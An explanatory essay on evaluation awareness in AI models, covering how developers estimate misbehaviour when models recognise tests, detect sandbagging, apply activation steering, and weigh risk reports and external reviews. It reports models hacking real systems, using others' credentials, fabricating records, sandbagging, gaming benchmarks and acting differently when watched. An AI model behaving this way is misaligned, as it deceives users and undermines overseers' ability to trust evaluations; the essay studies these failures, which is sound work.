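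P(it takes real use for a simulation) × P(it does harm when it believes it is in a simulation)

An obvious simulation is a good way to estimate how likely a model is to act in ways that would do severe harm if the situation were real, given that it believes it is in a simulation. In Anthropic's replication of the earlier Mythos 5 incident, this probability was roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If such a model mistook 1 in 1,000 real hacking jobs for a simulation and then behaved the same way, it would do severe harm in about 3 of every 10,000 jobs.

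Testers can also search transcripts of old tests for misbehaviour that went unnoticed. Anthropic first looked through about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, so the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

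Misbehaviour in a recognised test is also useful for testing safeguards, because a monitor has to catch harmful actions whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. OpenAI uses auditor agents to vary tasks and environments until a model misbehaves, then checks whether its safeguards would detect and contain the misbehaviour. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

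### When the model behaves well

Good behaviour in a recognised test is strong evidence against carelessness but almost no evidence against strategic misalignment. Suppose a developer thinks a model is 70% likely to be sound, 29% likely to be careless, and 1% likely to be strategic and misaligned. A careless model fails 5% of tests whether or not it recognises them, and the other two kinds never fail a test they recognise. After 100 clean results, the probability that the model is careless falls from 29% to about 0.2%. The probability that it is strategic and misaligned rises from 1% to 1.4%, because the results have nearly ruled out carelessness.

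The calculation assumes that a careless model is no more careful when it notices a test. If noticing halved its failure rate to 2.5%, then after 100 clean results the probability that the model is careless would still be about 3%.

Fixed tests can also show that a new model has become worse in some way. OpenAI gives successive models the same tests for known failings, such as bypassing explicit denials or hiding obstacles from users. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, such scores still helped to rank models. But if a new model recognises more tests, its scores can hide worse behaviour. Suppose two models misbehave only in tests they don't recognise. The older one recognises 20% of tests and misbehaves in 1% of the rest, while the newer one recognises 60% and misbehaves in 2% of the rest. Both misbehave in 0.8% of all tests, although the newer model is twice as likely to misbehave when it believes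 a scenario is real.

Better scores are also ambiguous even apart from awareness. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

When a model scores poorly on a test of dangerous skills, testers can search its reasoning for signs that it sandbagged, or held back on purpose. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes how Anthropic did this for that model with a random sample of 1,000 transcripts. The company assumed only that the model was unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it. With a large sample, this is reasonable if the model mentions sandbagging even occasionally. If a model sandbagged in 30% of runs and mentioned it in only 1% of those, 1,000 transcripts would have a 95% chance of containing at least one mention. thezvi objects that models may stop mentioning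 it just when they become dangerous.

### Lowering suspicion from inside

Instead of improving the scene, testers can try to change what the model makes of it. They take a direction like those in the probe experiments and push the model's activations along it while the model works. This is called activation steering. In the version that Heidari and colleagues used, the change at one layer is

new activations = old activations + α × m × v

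Here v is a direction of length 1 that points from "test" towards "real use", m is the average size of the activations at that layer, and α is the strength the researcher chooses. A positive α should make the model treat the scene as more real, and a negative α as less real.

Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. They needed a model whose behaviour in real use they already knew, so they trained one to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) during tests but not in real use. They also taught it that a particular cue always meant it was being tested. Steering made the model write code as if it were deployed, even when the cue was present.

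The researchers had built the steering direction from the original model, before this training. That makes the result more useful, because evaluators of a real model wouldn't know in advance which cues it had learned to detect. But type hints are a harmless habit that the researchers trained into the model on purpose. A model that had learned by itself to behave well in tests might represent the distinction between testing and real use differently.

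In 2025, Anthropic applied steering to Claude Sonnet 4.5 shortly before releasing it. According to the model's system card, suppressing internal representations linked to awareness of being tested made the model misbehave more often in some tests. This awareness may therefore partly explain the model's good behaviour in testing.

The 2026 experiments by Heidari and colleagues provide less evidence about whether steering can reduce suspicion. The researchers steered only four of their six open models, to save computing power. Steering towards "real use" didn't consistently make the models write less about being tested. The researchers had expected this, because the models mentioned tests so rarely that there was almost nothing to reduce. Strong steering also damaged the output, and Qwen3-32B sometimes returned empty answers. The ratings covered only signs of awareness in the answers, so they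 don't show whether steering made the models more or less honest.

### How steering can mislead

A change in behaviour after steering doesn't prove that suspicion had been holding the model back. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues told a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to hide its knowledge on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then measured how much of the lost accuracy they could recover.

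| Method | Share of lost accuracy recovered | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with a probe for test awareness | Under 5% | Under 18% |
| Steering with the best single feature | 25% | About 26% |
| Steering with a feature for Japanese emoticons | 21.8% | About 25% |
| Adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt | 83% | About 51% |

The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many components and labels each one. Features related to deception, testing or multiple-choice answers generally worked best, but the emoticon feature did nearly as well.

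Guessing may explain this. Each question has four answers, so a model that guesses gets about 25% right. The sandbagging model scored below that because it was avoiding correct answers, which shows some hidden knowledge of them. Steering that only made the model's choices random would raise its accuracy to 25% and seem to recover about 22% of the accuracy it had lost. The best feature recovered only slightly more. The added sentence recovered far more than guessing could, but it may have worked as a new instruction that overrode the old one.

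Steering can also change more than whether the model recognises the test. Test prompts often contain strange or harmful requests, so the direction for "test" may overlap with a direction for "this request is harmful". If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3, pushing the activations 10 units away from "test" also pushes them 3 units away from "harmful". The model might then misbehave more because it no longer detects harm that it would detect in real use. Testers can check for general disruption by steering equally hard in unrelated directions, but this doesn't rule out an overlap like this one.

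If steering changes nothing, the result is also hard to interpret. Suspicion may not have affected the model's behaviour, or the researchers may have found the wrong direction. A wrong direction is a serious possibility because Noël found that probe directions depend heavily on wording. Hua and colleagues could tell that their method worked only because they knew how their model behaved when it thought it was deployed.

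### An evaluator that gave no verdict

In early 2026, Apollo Research declined to give a formal verdict on the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model mentioned being tested often enough to make the evaluations unreliable, according to the system card cited by Heidari and colleagues. But Opus 4.6 rarely mentioned tests in the UK institute's comparison with Opus 4.5, so a high rate in one set of tests doesn't make every test of a model worthless.

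Apollo later gave essentially the same answer, but with figures, when it declined to draw any conclusion from GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour. Declining to give a verdict has the advantage that nobody can quote a reassuring number without the warning.

It also leaves the release decision to the developer, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6. thezvi thought this was the right decision, but that Anthropic's process was breaking down and wasn't on track to reliably get the decision right for Opus 5.

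### Arguments that don't need a convincing test

A developer can also argue that a model is safe without relying on tests it doesn't recognise. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model could not undermine the company's alignment assessment, partly because the model was unreliable at complex tasks. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

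The August report makes eight claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings. One is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. Anthropic supports this with its alignment assessment, its experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training processes, and an analysis of how it trained the current models.

These four lines of evidence would be more reassuring if they were independent. If each divided the odds of hidden misalignment by five, four independent lines would divide them by 625. But much of what Anthropic knows about earlier models also comes from tests. If those models recognised the tests too, that experience could be unreliable for the same reason as the assessment. The remaining two lines would divide the odds by only 25.

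Anthropic also has less confidence in its safeguards against misalignment that tests would miss. It says the safeguards would be "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent such harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic is making its tests more realistic by starting from real internal transcripts. The company also intends to keep lines of argument that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models after release. Monitoring gives evidence about real behaviour, but Kumari adds that, according to Anthropic, models may understand how they are overseen better than researchers believe, which would make it easier for them to exploit gaps in monitoring.

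METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

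The review was relatively lightweight and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but METR says the company removed nothing and that the review process changed none of its conclusions.

Arguing that a model is too limited to be dangerous requires an upper limit on what it can do, but a recognised test gives only a lower limit. Developers can get further evidence from training, which rewards full effort, and from ordinary work, where hiding an ability would make a model less useful. Neither shows much about skills that those tasks don't require, such as evading a monitor. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

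Jurkovic and colleagues at METR also read examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and judged the company's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic is counting on that monitoring in case its tests fail.
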